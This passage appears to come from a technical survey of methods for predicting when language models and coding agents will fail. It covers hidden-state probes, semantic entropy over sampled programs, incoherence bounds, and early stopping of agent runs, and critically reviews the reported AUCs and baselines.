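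A problem's difficulty for people can differ from its difficulty for a model, however. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Probes predicted human difficulty with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe's estimate of the model's success still predicted failures better than the human difficulty ratings did. At least in mathematics, then, some of the signal is specific to the model and can't be replaced by human ratings.

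### What the words of the prompt give away

The hidden state at the end of a prompt depends only on the prompt and the model's weights. A probe could therefore succeed by picking up topics or keywords that any text classifier would find. Kazei proposes counting a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats a classifier trained on features of the prompt, which is a stricter test than comparison with guessing. Di Cicco uses only one such feature, the prompt's length.

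In a broader comparison on LiveCodeBench, Lugoloobi and colleagues used linear probes to predict from the prompt whether at least one of five programs would pass. They compared the probes with two classifiers, one trained on the number of words in the prompt and the other on word frequencies, with more weight given to words that are rare across prompts. They also split the problems by each model's release date, which reduces the risk that the results reflect memorization.

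| Model | Solved within five attempts | AUC, hidden states | AUC, word frequencies | AUC, prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 77% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 77% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
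| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 79% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

For the two Qwen models, the probe and the length classifier scored about as well as Di Cicco's did. But a classifier based on word frequencies, a much stronger baseline than prompt length, came within 0.06 of the probe for these models and slightly outperformed it for the DeepSeek model. The test set has 341 problems, and the smaller Qwen model solved only about 48 of them, so gaps of a few hundredths could be due to chance. Most of what these probes predict can be predicted from the words in the problem statement, without access to the model's internals.

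The Qwen models could write up to 4,096 tokens, four times Di Cicco's limit. An AUC of about 0.9 therefore doesn't require a tight limit, although his limit may still have affected his labels.

The signal was weakest for gpt-oss-20b, the strongest model in the table. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that reasoning at length makes success harder to predict from the prompt. Their main evidence is that the average AUC on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high one. About four fifths of this fall comes from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, and the model missed only two of them at the high setting. On MATH, with 5,000 test problems, the AUC hardly changed (0.85 and 0.86). The AMC results are better evidence for a decline, since the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on 2,975 problems.

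On LiveCodeBench, more reasoning barely changed the pass rate or the AUC. The weaker result for gpt-oss-20b there may depend more on which problems it fails than on how long it reasons. Either way, an AUC near 0.9 for a small model is a poor predictor of how well a probe would work on a stronger one.

### Predicting answers from the question alone

A probe that detects difficulty in one subject may be useless in another. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's hidden state at the end of each question, before it answered, and used trivia questions from TriviaQA to find a class-means direction that separates questions the model got right from those it got wrong. They then tested that direction on other subjects without refitting it.

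The other sets covered the birth years of well-known people, the countries that cities belong to, Olympic gold medal winners, simple sums such as 5 plus 2, and multi-step school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table gives the AUC of the TriviaQA direction on each set.

| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Simple sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
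| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

The direction transferred well to other factual questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared it with a classifier that used a separate OpenAI model's embeddings of the questions. On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier did better for five of the six models. The direction did better for every model on birth years, cities and simple sums, and for all but Qwen 2.5 7B on medals. The direction therefore contains information about what the model knows that isn't in the wording of the question.

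The researchers describe the signal as strongest in Llama 3.3 70B. Its AUC was the highest on TriviaQA and medals and tied for the highest on cities, but it was the second lowest on birth years and no better than guessing on GSM8K. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model of its size, so the comparison doesn't show that the signal changes steadily with scale.

The weak result on mathematics concerns problems that need several steps, since every model did well on simple sums. Hidden states do contain some information about success on GSM8K. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe on GSM8K itself and reached an AUC of 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.60 for the trivia direction in the same model. However, the models may have had to give different kinds of answer in the two studies. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' models solved only 11 to 44% of the problems, while even a model with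 1.5 billion parameters solved 69% in Lugoloobi and colleagues' study. The lower rates suggest that the models had to answer without writing out their working.

Contest programming is more like GSM8K than trivia, because success depends on finding a method and carrying it out. A direction found with factual questions is therefore unlikely to help much on code. Neither study tested transfer to programming, and Lugoloobi and colleagues trained separate probes for LiveCodeBench.

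Part of the trivia probes' success comes from predicting when a model will decline to answer. Some models answered "I don't know", which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted as wrong, and these questions scored lowest of all along the direction. The researchers take these low scores as a sign that the direction measures confidence. Code probes lack this advantage because a model asked for a program usually writes one whether or not it can solve the task, as the earlier attempt to make code models say "I don't know" showed.

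### Deciding where to spend more effort

A probe that recognises only difficulty can still save a developer time and money. In the invented example, suppose a developer can send 100 of the 300 tasks to a person before the model writes any code. A random selection would include about 62 tasks that the model would fail, while the hard tier would include 95.

Extra effort does not always help most on the tasks that are most likely to fail. If every task in a tier had the same chance of success on each attempt, a second attempt at each of its 100 tasks would solve about 21 more in the medium tier, 16 more in the easy tier and 5 more in the hard tier. This assumes that tests can identify the program that works. Paying for a stronger model may also be wasted money on the hardest tasks, because it may fail them too. A developer therefore needs to estimate how much extra effort would help, as well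 as how likely a task is to fail without it.

Lugoloobi and colleagues address this by training a separate probe for each available model. For every question, they choose the model with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − k × expected cost,

where k sets how much a saving is worth. They tested the rule on mathematics with two 7-billion-parameter models and gpt-oss-20b at its three reasoning settings. On MATH, it solved 92.1% of the problems for $12.56, including the cost of reading each question with every model. Using gpt-oss-20b at the high setting for everything solved 92.0% and cost $40.00.

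Avoiding the high setting would have achieved most of this saving without the probes, since the medium setting alone solved 91.4% for $11.78. A perfect predictor that always chose the cheapest successful model would have solved 95.7% for $6.44, so better predictions could still improve the results. The researchers did not test the rule on programming tasks.

### Two attempts at the same task

A probe that uses only the prompt's hidden state can't help choose between two programs for the same task, because it gives both the same score. The same is true of the prompt-only confidence scores discussed earlier and of probes that predict from the prompt how much a model's answers will disagree.

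A probe can tell attempts at the same question apart only if it uses hidden states from after the model has started to answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind of probe on models that pass each token through the same layers several times. The probe used the first 48 tokens of each answer, before the model had stated its result. Each comparison paired a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so differences in question difficulty could not affect the result. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and features of the question.

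The signal was real, but the text also contained it. A classifier using word frequencies from the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs. In a second set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually stated its result sooner than the right one. The probe was right in 76% of the pairs where this happened and in only 52% of the rest, so it may mostly have detected answers that reached a conclusion too quickly.

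*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses another control, which also works when there is only one attempt per problem. It removes the effects of difficulty, problem source and reasoning length from the probe's final score rather than from every dimension of the hidden state. On LiveCodeBench, the same adjustment would show how much a prompt-only probe adds to each problem's existing difficulty label.

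## Probes trained to detect disagreement between a model's own samples

Most of the probes described so far were trained on test results, so they may detect difficulty, length or style instead of the model's uncertainty. Training a probe on that uncertainty tests the low-confidence signal more directly. The model writes several programs for each task, and researchers measure how much the programs disagree. They then train the probe, without using test results, to predict that disagreement from a single hidden state.

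### The entropy of ten programs

The usual measure of disagreement is semantic entropy. For code, researchers sample several programs for one task and put those that behave alike in the same group. If pⱼ is the share of programs in group j,

semantic entropy = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ.

Suppose ten programs, grouped by behavior, fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten behaved alike and 2.30 (ln 10) if no two did.

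The entropy would still be 0.80 if the seven programs were wrong and the single one was right. It is also computed once per task, so all ten programs get the same score and it can't help choose among them, though the group sizes can. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) sampled 100 programs for each of 219 LiveCodeBench problems, half from GPT-4o and half from the weaker Claude 3 Haiku. A random program was correct 34% of the time, compared with 49% for a program from the largest group. A probe trained to predict entropy discards which group a program belongs to.

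### Why the groups should rest on behavior

Semantic entropy was first a measure for prose, where a language model can judge whether two answers mean the same thing. In code, similar text doesn't reliably mean similar behavior. Ravuri and Amarasinghe point out that replacing `<` with `<=` may barely change a text embedding but can flip the result of every test. Two correct programs can also look nothing alike.

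No general method can decide whether two programs agree on every possible input. One approximation is to run both on a limited set of inputs and compare the outputs. If they differ on a share δ of inputs, the chance that m random inputs all miss the difference is

(1 − δ)^m.

If a bug affects 1% of inputs, ten random inputs miss it 90% of the time and 100 miss it 37% of the time. The other common approximation is symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and searches for values that make the programs behave differently.

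In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (March 2026), Wei, Dong and colleagues compared five ways of grouping programs: a model that judges whether one text implies another, text embeddings, CodeBLEU (which measures overlap in wording and structure), symbolic execution, and running the programs on inputs written by another model. They sampled 12 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and calculated how strongly entropy correlated with the average share of hidden tests passed. Running the programs gave the strongest correlation for all four models compared. Text embeddings, implication and symbolic execution generally gave much weaker correlations. CodeBLEU captured some differences between algorithms but missed small changes that alter behavior.

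With groups formed by running the programs, the correlation between semantic entropy and the share of tests passed was between −0.60 and −0.74 for seven models. A correlation of −1 would mean that the share falls in an exact straight line as entropy rises. Entropy calculated from token probabilities was a much weaker predictor, with correlations between −0.43 and +0.27. Weighting programs by their probability instead of equally changed the correlation for semantic entropy by less than 0.01.

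Symbolic execution had looked better in earlier work. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) used it to group five GPT-3.5 programs per problem and found correlations of about −0.5 on LiveCodeBench. Grouping by implication gave −0.04 on the easy problems. The paper's score adds up −ln pⱼ without the weights pⱼ, so it depends heavily on the number of groups. In both studies, the symbolic execution tool counted two programs as equivalent if it found no difference before time ran out, which can hide disagreement on complex problems. Wei and colleagues also found that the tool tested programs on invalid inputs, such as negative array lengths.

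Sharma and David report that a cut-off on their score wrongly accepted only 0.01% of programs. Their other figures imply a higher rate. The cut-off classified 81.2% of cases correctly and wrongly rejected 17.5%, which leaves about 1.3% wrongly accepted.

### How much of the signal is difficulty

Hard problems cause both more disagreement and more failures, so difficulty alone could produce these correlations. The best evidence on this comes from *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026), which reports results separately for the three difficulty levels of LiveCodeBench.

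Their score also takes into account how much the groups differ. In one of their examples, ten programs split 8 to 2 on two different tasks, so both tasks have an entropy of 0.50. On the first task, the two groups differed on one input in ten, because two programs crashed on negative numbers, and the model's first program was correct. On the second, the groups differed on every input and both were wrong. The score multiplies each other group's share by its distance from the first program's group:

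score = Σ pⱼ × distance(first program's group, group j).

It is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the first task. For the second it is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, because the model's first program was in the smaller group.

The score's AUC for predicting whether GPT-4o-mini's first program would pass was 0.844 on all LiveCodeBench problems, 0.796 on easy ones, 0.752 on medium ones and 0.829 on hard ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the AUC was 0.825 overall, 0.733 on medium problems and 0.839 on hard ones. It was 0.482 on easy problems, but the model failed fewer than 5% of them, so this figure is unreliable. Most of the score's predictive power therefore remains within a difficulty level, although problems at the same level can still differ in difficulty.

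The distances improve prediction less than running the programs does. When another language model judged which of GPT-4o-mini's programs were equivalent, semantic entropy had an AUC of only 0.607. In a separate test of time limits, He, Sharma and David report an AUC of 0.824 for what appears to be ordinary semantic entropy with programs grouped by running them, close to the 0.844 of their own score. On BigCodeBench, where a task can have several valid outputs, they had to group programs by whether the programs met conditions in the specification, and the AUC fell to 0.668.

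### Predicting entropy from one hidden state

Measuring entropy this way means writing and running many programs for every task. A trained probe could avoid this work, as Kossen and colleagues showed for prose in 2024. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) tried the same approach on code with three small models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

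Rakasi and colleagues sampled several programs per task, used symbolic execution to group them, and labeled each task as having high or low entropy. Symbolic execution did poorly in Wei and colleagues' comparison, so some of these labels may be wrong. The probe was a small neural network that took one token's hidden states from the last three layers, joined into a single vector. Rakasi and colleagues trained one version on the token just before the model starts writing and another on the second-to-last token of the finished output.

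The table shows how well each version distinguished high from low entropy, and how strongly the probe's score and the average token entropy correlated with passing the HumanEval tests.

| Model | AUC for entropy, before writing | AUC for entropy, near the end | Correlation with passing, probe | Correlation with passing, token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.89 | 0.75 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
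| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.67 | 0.76 | −0.48 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.62 | 0.88 | −0.42 | −0.22 |

All six AUCs are above 0.5, so the hidden states probably contain information about how much the model's samples will disagree. It is less clear which token is better. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 0.04, which suggests a test set of about 25 tasks, and with so few tasks an AUC can easily be off by 0.1.

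The probe predicted failure better than token entropy for Qwen and DeepSeek but worse for Llama. Rakasi and colleagues call all these correlations weak, but correlations with a pass-or-fail outcome tend to look small. If the probe's scores followed equally wide bell curves for passing and failing programs, its correlations would correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.61 for Llama, 0.85 for Qwen and 0.75 for DeepSeek. The Qwen and DeepSeek values are similar to those of many probes trained on test results.

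The probe predicts entropy imperfectly and entropy predicts failure imperfectly, so information can be lost at either step. Rakasi and colleagues don't report how well the measured entropy itself predicted failure, so we can't tell from their results which loss is larger. They found a much stronger correlation for a score they call P(True), at 0.84 for Llama and 0.78 for Qwen. But they calculated this score by running the benchmark's tests on several samples, so it measures the model's success rate on the task rather than its uncertainty.

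### Deciding when to try again

Rakasi and colleagues then used the probes to decide when a model should correct itself. In the first method, the model writes a program and, if the probe's score is above a threshold, samples new ones until one scores below it or the model has made five attempts. If none does, the model keeps the program with the lowest score. In the second method, the probe is applied to the hidden state before the model writes the program. If the score is high, the model compares possible continuations during decoding wherever its next token is uncertain. The third method doesn't use the probe. The model retries until a program passes the tests, again with at most five attempts.

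The table gives the number of tasks solved, calculated from the reported pass rates.

| Benchmark | Model | Single attempt | Retry if probe is uncertain | Careful decoding if probe is uncertain | Retry until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (31 tasks) | Llama | 12 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| HumanEval (31 tasks) | Qwen | 25 | 24 | 24 | 27 |
| HumanEval (31 tasks) | DeepSeek | 19 | 18 | 17 | 27 |
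| BigCodeBench (155 tasks) | Llama | 42 | 37 | 39 | 57 |
| BigCodeBench (155 tasks) | Qwen | 46 | 40 | 39 | 58 |
| BigCodeBench (155 tasks) | DeepSeek | 28 | 37 | 29 | 59 |

Retrying when the probe was uncertain lowered the number of solved tasks in five of the six cases, and Rakasi and colleagues conclude that weak uncertainty signals can be harmful. But the total fell only from 172 to 165 out of 558, and in several cases the difference was a single task. The results therefore show no benefit from retrying and give only weak evidence of harm.

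One reason for the failure is that the model chose the most probable token at each step in its first attempt but sampled at random in later ones. Random sampling tends to produce worse programs, so a retry can replace a correct program with an incorrect one. The training labels may be another reason, since all programs for a task share one entropy label. The attempt with the lowest score may therefore be no better than the others.

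The running times suggest that the probe also flagged many correct programs. On HumanEval, Qwen solved 25 of 31 tasks on its first attempt, but retrying took 4.1 times as long as a single attempt. Because the limit was five attempts, the model probably rewrote most of its programs, including many that already worked.

Retrying until the tests passed solved 242 tasks. This method has an unfair advantage because the same tests decided when to stop and graded the result. It also needs tests, which the probe was meant to replace. Rakasi and colleagues suggest instead using the probe to decide when to run tests. That would only require the probe to tell tasks apart, but they didn't try it.

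### Introspective uncertainty estimation

In his thesis, Klassert calls his method introspective uncertainty estimation, but he trains his probes on test results, as with the classifiers for finished programs described earlier. He deliberately leaves out methods that compare several samples, so his results don't show whether the model was unsure.

Klassert collected programs from four open models on LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench. The best probes used the hidden state of a single token and reached an AUC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench. Choosing tokens by their entropy, or feeding the probe a sequence of hidden states, did not consistently improve the results. The highest F1 was 0.96, but for a model that passes 80% of the time, labeling every program as correct would give 0.89. The probes often performed worse when he tested them on different tasks or kinds of programming.

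Klassert also trained probes to find faulty lines. To label the lines, he had incorrect programs repaired automatically and compared each one with its repaired version. Finding faulty lines in a mixture of correct and incorrect programs was much harder than judging whole programs. But when the program was known to be wrong, at least one of the three highest-scoring lines was faulty 81% of the time in the best setting. For comparison, three random lines from a ten-line program with one faulty line would include it 30% of the time.

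### When every sample makes the same mistake

If a model makes the same mistake in every sample, the entropy across those samples is zero, so even a perfect entropy probe would miss the error. Token confidence likewise misses errors that the model makes with high confidence.

In an example from Wei and colleagues, a program must go backwards through a list until it has collected every number from 1 to k, then return the number of steps. Qwen3-8B wrote three programs with different code but the same mistake of counting only the numbers between 1 and k, so their entropy was zero. GLM4-9B made a different mistake, so combining the two models' programs revealed the disagreement.

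To measure how often this happens, Wei and colleagues sampled six programs for each easy LiveCodeBench problem and looked at problems where at least three were wrong. At least five of the six programs had the same wrong behavior in 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When they took three programs from each model instead, the figure fell to 6%, partly because if only one model gets a problem wrong, its three programs can't form a group of five.

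Shared mistakes also appear to be common in a stronger model. Wei and colleagues chose a program from the largest group of gpt-oss-20b's answers for each task, then used entropy to decide whether to accept it. If they allowed 5% of wrong answers through, they could accept 40.5% of the correct ones. If they allowed 10% through, they could accept 80.8%, almost exactly double. This would happen if many answers tied at the lowest entropy, so that accepting fewer meant picking among them at random. If so, at least a tenth of the wrong answers came from tasks where the samples agreed completely or nearly so.

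Adding Qwen3-Coder-30B as a second model raised the share of correct answers accepted at the 5% limit from 40.5% to 60.4%. Combining Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B gave a correlation of −0.74 between entropy and correctness, which was stronger than the −0.67 for Qwen3-8B alone but the same as for GLM4-9B alone.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe found a similar pattern in the mistakes that passed their filter, which returns a program only if its group is large enough. After they excluded seven problems with several valid answers, one threshold returned programs for 36.8% of problems, with an error rate of 2%. A stricter threshold returned programs for 15.6%, with no errors. They chose both thresholds using the errors on these problems, so the error rates could be higher on new ones. They traced the remaining confident mistakes mainly to overlooked requirements and wrong algorithms, not random slips.

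They saw no errors when the largest group contained more than 57 of the 100 programs. Each of the two models had written 50, so a group of that size had to include programs from both. This threshold may therefore work less well with samples from a single model.

### What disagreement proves

Agreement doesn't prove that a program is right, but disagreement does prove that something is wrong, provided that each input has only one correct output. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference, turn this into a bound. They define incoherence as the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a random input, and error as the probability that one sampled program gives the wrong output. They prove that

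incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

When two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong. The probability that at least one of two programs is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities, so the disagreement rate can't exceed twice the error rate.

In the example of ten programs split 7, 2 and 1, suppose the three groups give different outputs on every input. Two programs drawn at random with replacement disagree with probability 1 − (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.46, so the error must be at least half that, or 0.23. The error is 0.3 if the largest group is right and 1 if no group is. If all ten programs agree, the bound is zero, which doesn't rule out any error rate.

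Valentin and colleagues say that their method produces no false positives, which is true for tasks but not for individual programs. If nine of the ten programs a model writes for a task are correct, the method flags the task as one the model sometimes fails, but the program a developer receives is probably correct.

They tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. On average, programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks where the researchers found an error and 66% of those on HumanEval. In the remaining third or so, the programs agreed, usually because they all made the same mistake. Some of these cases may come from ambiguous descriptions that every sample interpreted the same way. Average error was still lower when the programs agreed, at 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks.

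He, Sharma and David report that incoherence did much worse on LiveCodeBench, with an AUC of 0.534 for GPT-4o-mini. Another of their scores reached 0.826, although it equals half the incoherence except in how it counts crashes. Halving a score doesn't change its AUC, so the gap must come from the treatment of crashes, the choice of inputs or other details of the implementation. The low figure is therefore weak evidence against incoherence itself.

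Comparing more samples, or sampling at a higher temperature, detects more errors. For GPT-4o on MBPP, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the detection rate from 54% to 81%. Some of this increase may come from random slips that the higher temperature introduced, which are easy to detect because few samples share them. At a temperature of 0.6, comparing two programs per task detected 40% of the tasks with errors, comparing ten detected 72%, and comparing 50 detected 81%. The cost rose from about $9 for ten programs per task to $44 for 50, and even with 50, the programs showed no disagreement on 19% of the tasks with errors.

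## Probes on coding agents working in real repositories

The code probes described so far mostly deal with one finished program or the prompt for one. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, opening files, running commands and editing an existing repository, often over dozens of steps, so the program changes during the run. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (July 2026), Silva, Tu and Monperrus tested whether an agent's hidden states indicate that the current version of the program is correct and how later edits will turn out.

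The researchers used two models with open weights, Poolside's Laguna-XS.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The models have 33 and 35 billion parameters, as Daniel Vaughan (2026) notes in a blog post about the study, but only about 3 billion are active at a time. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks selected from SWE-bench, and SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks in several programming languages. The researchers recorded 22,714 runs of up to 100 steps each, with 79,480 code edits in total. The median run had only two edits, which matters for the look-ahead results below.

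### Labels for a program that keeps changing

Silva and colleagues trained logistic regression probes for four properties of the program:

- whether the code parses
- whether it passes all of the task's tests
- whether it fails fewer tests than at the start
- whether it breaks something that used to work

A probe reads the hidden state of one token at step s and predicts the property at step s + k, where k is the look-ahead. With k = 0, the label describes the program at step s. The program changes only when the agent edits it, so all tokens between two edits share the label of the version that the first edit produced.

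The table shows the AUC for the current program at the best of five layers.

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code parses | 0.571 | 0.587 | 0.779 | 0.737 |
| Passes all tests | 0.727 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.832 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.708 | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.841 |
| Breaks something that worked | 0.678 | 0.721 | 0.745 | 0.792 |

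Qwen's probes for full correctness reach an AUC of 0.83 on both benchmarks, about 0.10 higher than Laguna's. Both models have 40 layers, and the correctness signal is strongest in the middle ones. For Qwen on Verified, the AUC is 0.65 at layer 1, between 0.81 and 0.83 at layers 11, 21 and 31, and 0.75 at layer 40. The AUCs at those three middle layers are so close that choosing the best layer can't have inflated the result much.

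When the researchers shuffled the labels, the AUC fell to about 0.50 for every property, which suggests that the probes' original scores don't come from fitting noise. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any confound, such as task difficulty, so this check doesn't rule out that the probes detect difficulty rather than correctness.

The parsing probes have a low Brier score, although their AUC on Verified is below 0.6. Silva and colleagues explain that the agents almost always write valid code, so a probe can get a low Brier score by making nearly the same forecast every time. CodeLlama's calibrated confidence on BigCodeBench also scored well by being nearly constant.

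The probes for full correctness also transfer between the benchmarks. Qwen's best probe had an AUC of 0.767 when trained on Verified and tested on Pro, and 0.781 in the other direction. Laguna's had AUCs of 0.645 and 0.669. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the probes can't have reached these scores just because they learned which tasks the model usually fails. They could still be relying on a general sign of difficulty or on other shortcuts available in an agent's run. The parsing probes did not transfer, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

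### Test results already in the context

An agent can run code and read the output, which the models in the single-function experiments could not do. It can't see the benchmark's tests, but it can run the repository's existing tests and write new ones. Once a test result such as "3 failed" appears in the context, the hidden states of later tokens can carry that information. A probe that picks up this information has detected a test result, which a developer could find by searching the log.

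*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses only the text of 147,002 coding-agent runs, shows that agents run tests early. Among the Qwen3-Coder-480B runs still active at 20,000 tokens, 88% had already executed a test command, while only 33% had made a detectable edit. A probe could therefore rely on test output, and neither shuffled labels nor transfer between benchmarks would reveal this, since failed tests look much the same in any repository. It would help to probe only the tokens between an edit and the next command output, and to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the text of the context.

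Another possible shortcut is for a probe to predict correctness partly from how long the agent has been working. Every repository fails its task's tests at the start, so the program can be correct only after some work.

### Predicting edits before the agent makes them

More surprisingly, Silva and colleagues claim that the agent's hidden states contain information about its future edits. They trained probes to predict the program's properties up to 50 steps ahead, and the AUC stayed above 0.5 (chance) up to at least 25 steps ahead in nearly all layers. They call this the agent's latent programming horizon.

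For Laguna and full correctness, the best probe's AUC fell from about 0.77 at the edit to about 0.55 25 steps before it on Verified, and from about 0.82 to about 0.65 on Pro. Further back, it levelled off at around 0.52 on Verified and 0.60 on Pro. The starting values are higher than in the table because this test used different data. Looking 50 steps ahead excludes every run shorter than 50 steps, so this test kept only 40 to 60% of the runs. A second version, which looked at most 15 steps ahead, kept 90 to 99% of the runs, and AUC rose towards the edit in the same way.

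The future label is often the same as the current one, so these results don't yet show foresight. For example, a program might fail until an edit fixes it at step 45 of a 60-step run. The label ten steps ahead exists for steps 1 to 50 and differs from the current label only at steps 35 to 44. A rule that repeats the current label would be right at 40 of those 50 steps. The median run has two edits, so the label has few chances to change.

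A probe that reads only the current state would therefore also predict the future to some extent. If its scores depend on nothing but whether the program is correct now,

AUC at k steps = 0.5 + (a − b) × (AUC now − 0.5).

Here a is the share of programs that are correct now among those that will be correct k steps later, and b is the same share among those that will be wrong k steps later. On Verified, an AUC of 0.55 at 25 steps requires a to exceed b by only 0.19. For example, a probe that detected only current correctness would reach that AUC if 30% of the eventually correct programs were already correct, compared with 11% of the others. On Pro, the difference would have to be about 0.47, so programs would have to stay correct or stay wrong much more often.

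The recorded labels would show whether they persist this much, but Silva and colleagues compare their curves with random guessing, not with a rule that repeats the current label. A stricter test would use only moments when the program is wrong and measure how well the probe predicts which ones lead to a correct version k steps later. Repeating the current label would then score exactly 0.5.

Even that test wouldn't control for task difficulty. Difficulty doesn't change during a run, so a probe that detects hard tasks should predict the outcome about equally well at any distance. This would explain why the AUC levels off above 0.5. Ruling out this explanation requires comparing attempts at the same task.

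### Successful and failed runs at the same task

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison using the Verified runs from the same dataset. Each model attempted each of the 500 tasks ten times. Laguna had both successes and failures on 203 tasks, and Qwen on 174.

The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns to predict whether the run would solve the task. They kept all attempts at a task on the same side of each split. The average within-task AUC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one setting, for Qwen, differed significantly from guessing, with an AUC of 0.551.

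The Laguna test excluded runs above 16,000 tokens to save memory, which left 142 tasks with mixed outcomes. This was still enough data to rule out a within-task AUC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal such as 0.53. The probes did work on known signals: they recovered the length of the run almost perfectly and could identify the repository.

Length alone also predicted better than the probes across tasks. For Laguna, a classifier that used only the token position and the number of turns had a pooled AUC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's at all four points. Within tasks, the classifier's AUC was 0.50, which is chance. Bulut found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, where an early probe on a 7-billion-parameter model had a pooled AUC of 0.849 but did no better than guessing on 22 problems with 256 attempts each.

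These results are strong evidence that probes can't predict early in a particular run whether it will succeed. They don't refute the 0.83 for full correctness, because they are about predicting the final outcome at a point when many agents may not have edited anything. Nobody has yet reported how well a probe for the current program's correctness separates good versions from bad ones within a task.

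A signal specific to the run does appear later. On the same dataset, classifiers that used an agent's observable behavior performed close to chance in the first turns but reached a within-task AUC of 0.656 on complete runs. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar delay in text-based predictions for Qwen3-Coder-480B, where the score rose from about 0.50 at 20,000 tokens to 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000. Only 23% of runs were still active at 60,000 tokens.

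The signal may also be weaker in more capable models. Across 17 models in another dataset, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the within-task AUC of predictions based on behavior fell as capability rose, from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, so capability may not be the cause.

### Stopping a failing run early

The obvious use for such a signal is to stop a run that is going to fail before it uses more computation. Most systems for coding agents do this from the text of the run, which also works with closed models. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small language models to read an agent's last three actions and their results and estimate the chance of failure. They also worked out when stopping pays:

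new cost per solved task / old cost per solved task = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r).

The monitor saves a fraction g of the running cost, adds a fraction m for its own use, and stops a fraction r of the runs that would have succeeded. The cost per solved task falls only if g is greater than m + r. When Claude Opus 5 monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verified, it predicted failure better than any other monitor in the study, with an AUC of 0.747. But it saved only 16% of the running cost and added 45%, so each solved task cost 35% more.

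StopLoss is far cheaper to run. On replayed Verified runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, its main version cut the cost per solved task by 4.5%, stopping 6 of 119 failing runs and 3 of 306 successful ones. On part of SWE-bench Pro the saving was 24%, but StopLoss stopped 40 runs that would have succeeded and only 30 that would have failed. The cost per solved task fell because total spending dropped by about 45% while 28% of the solutions were lost, which is a bad trade for a developer who needs the tasks done.

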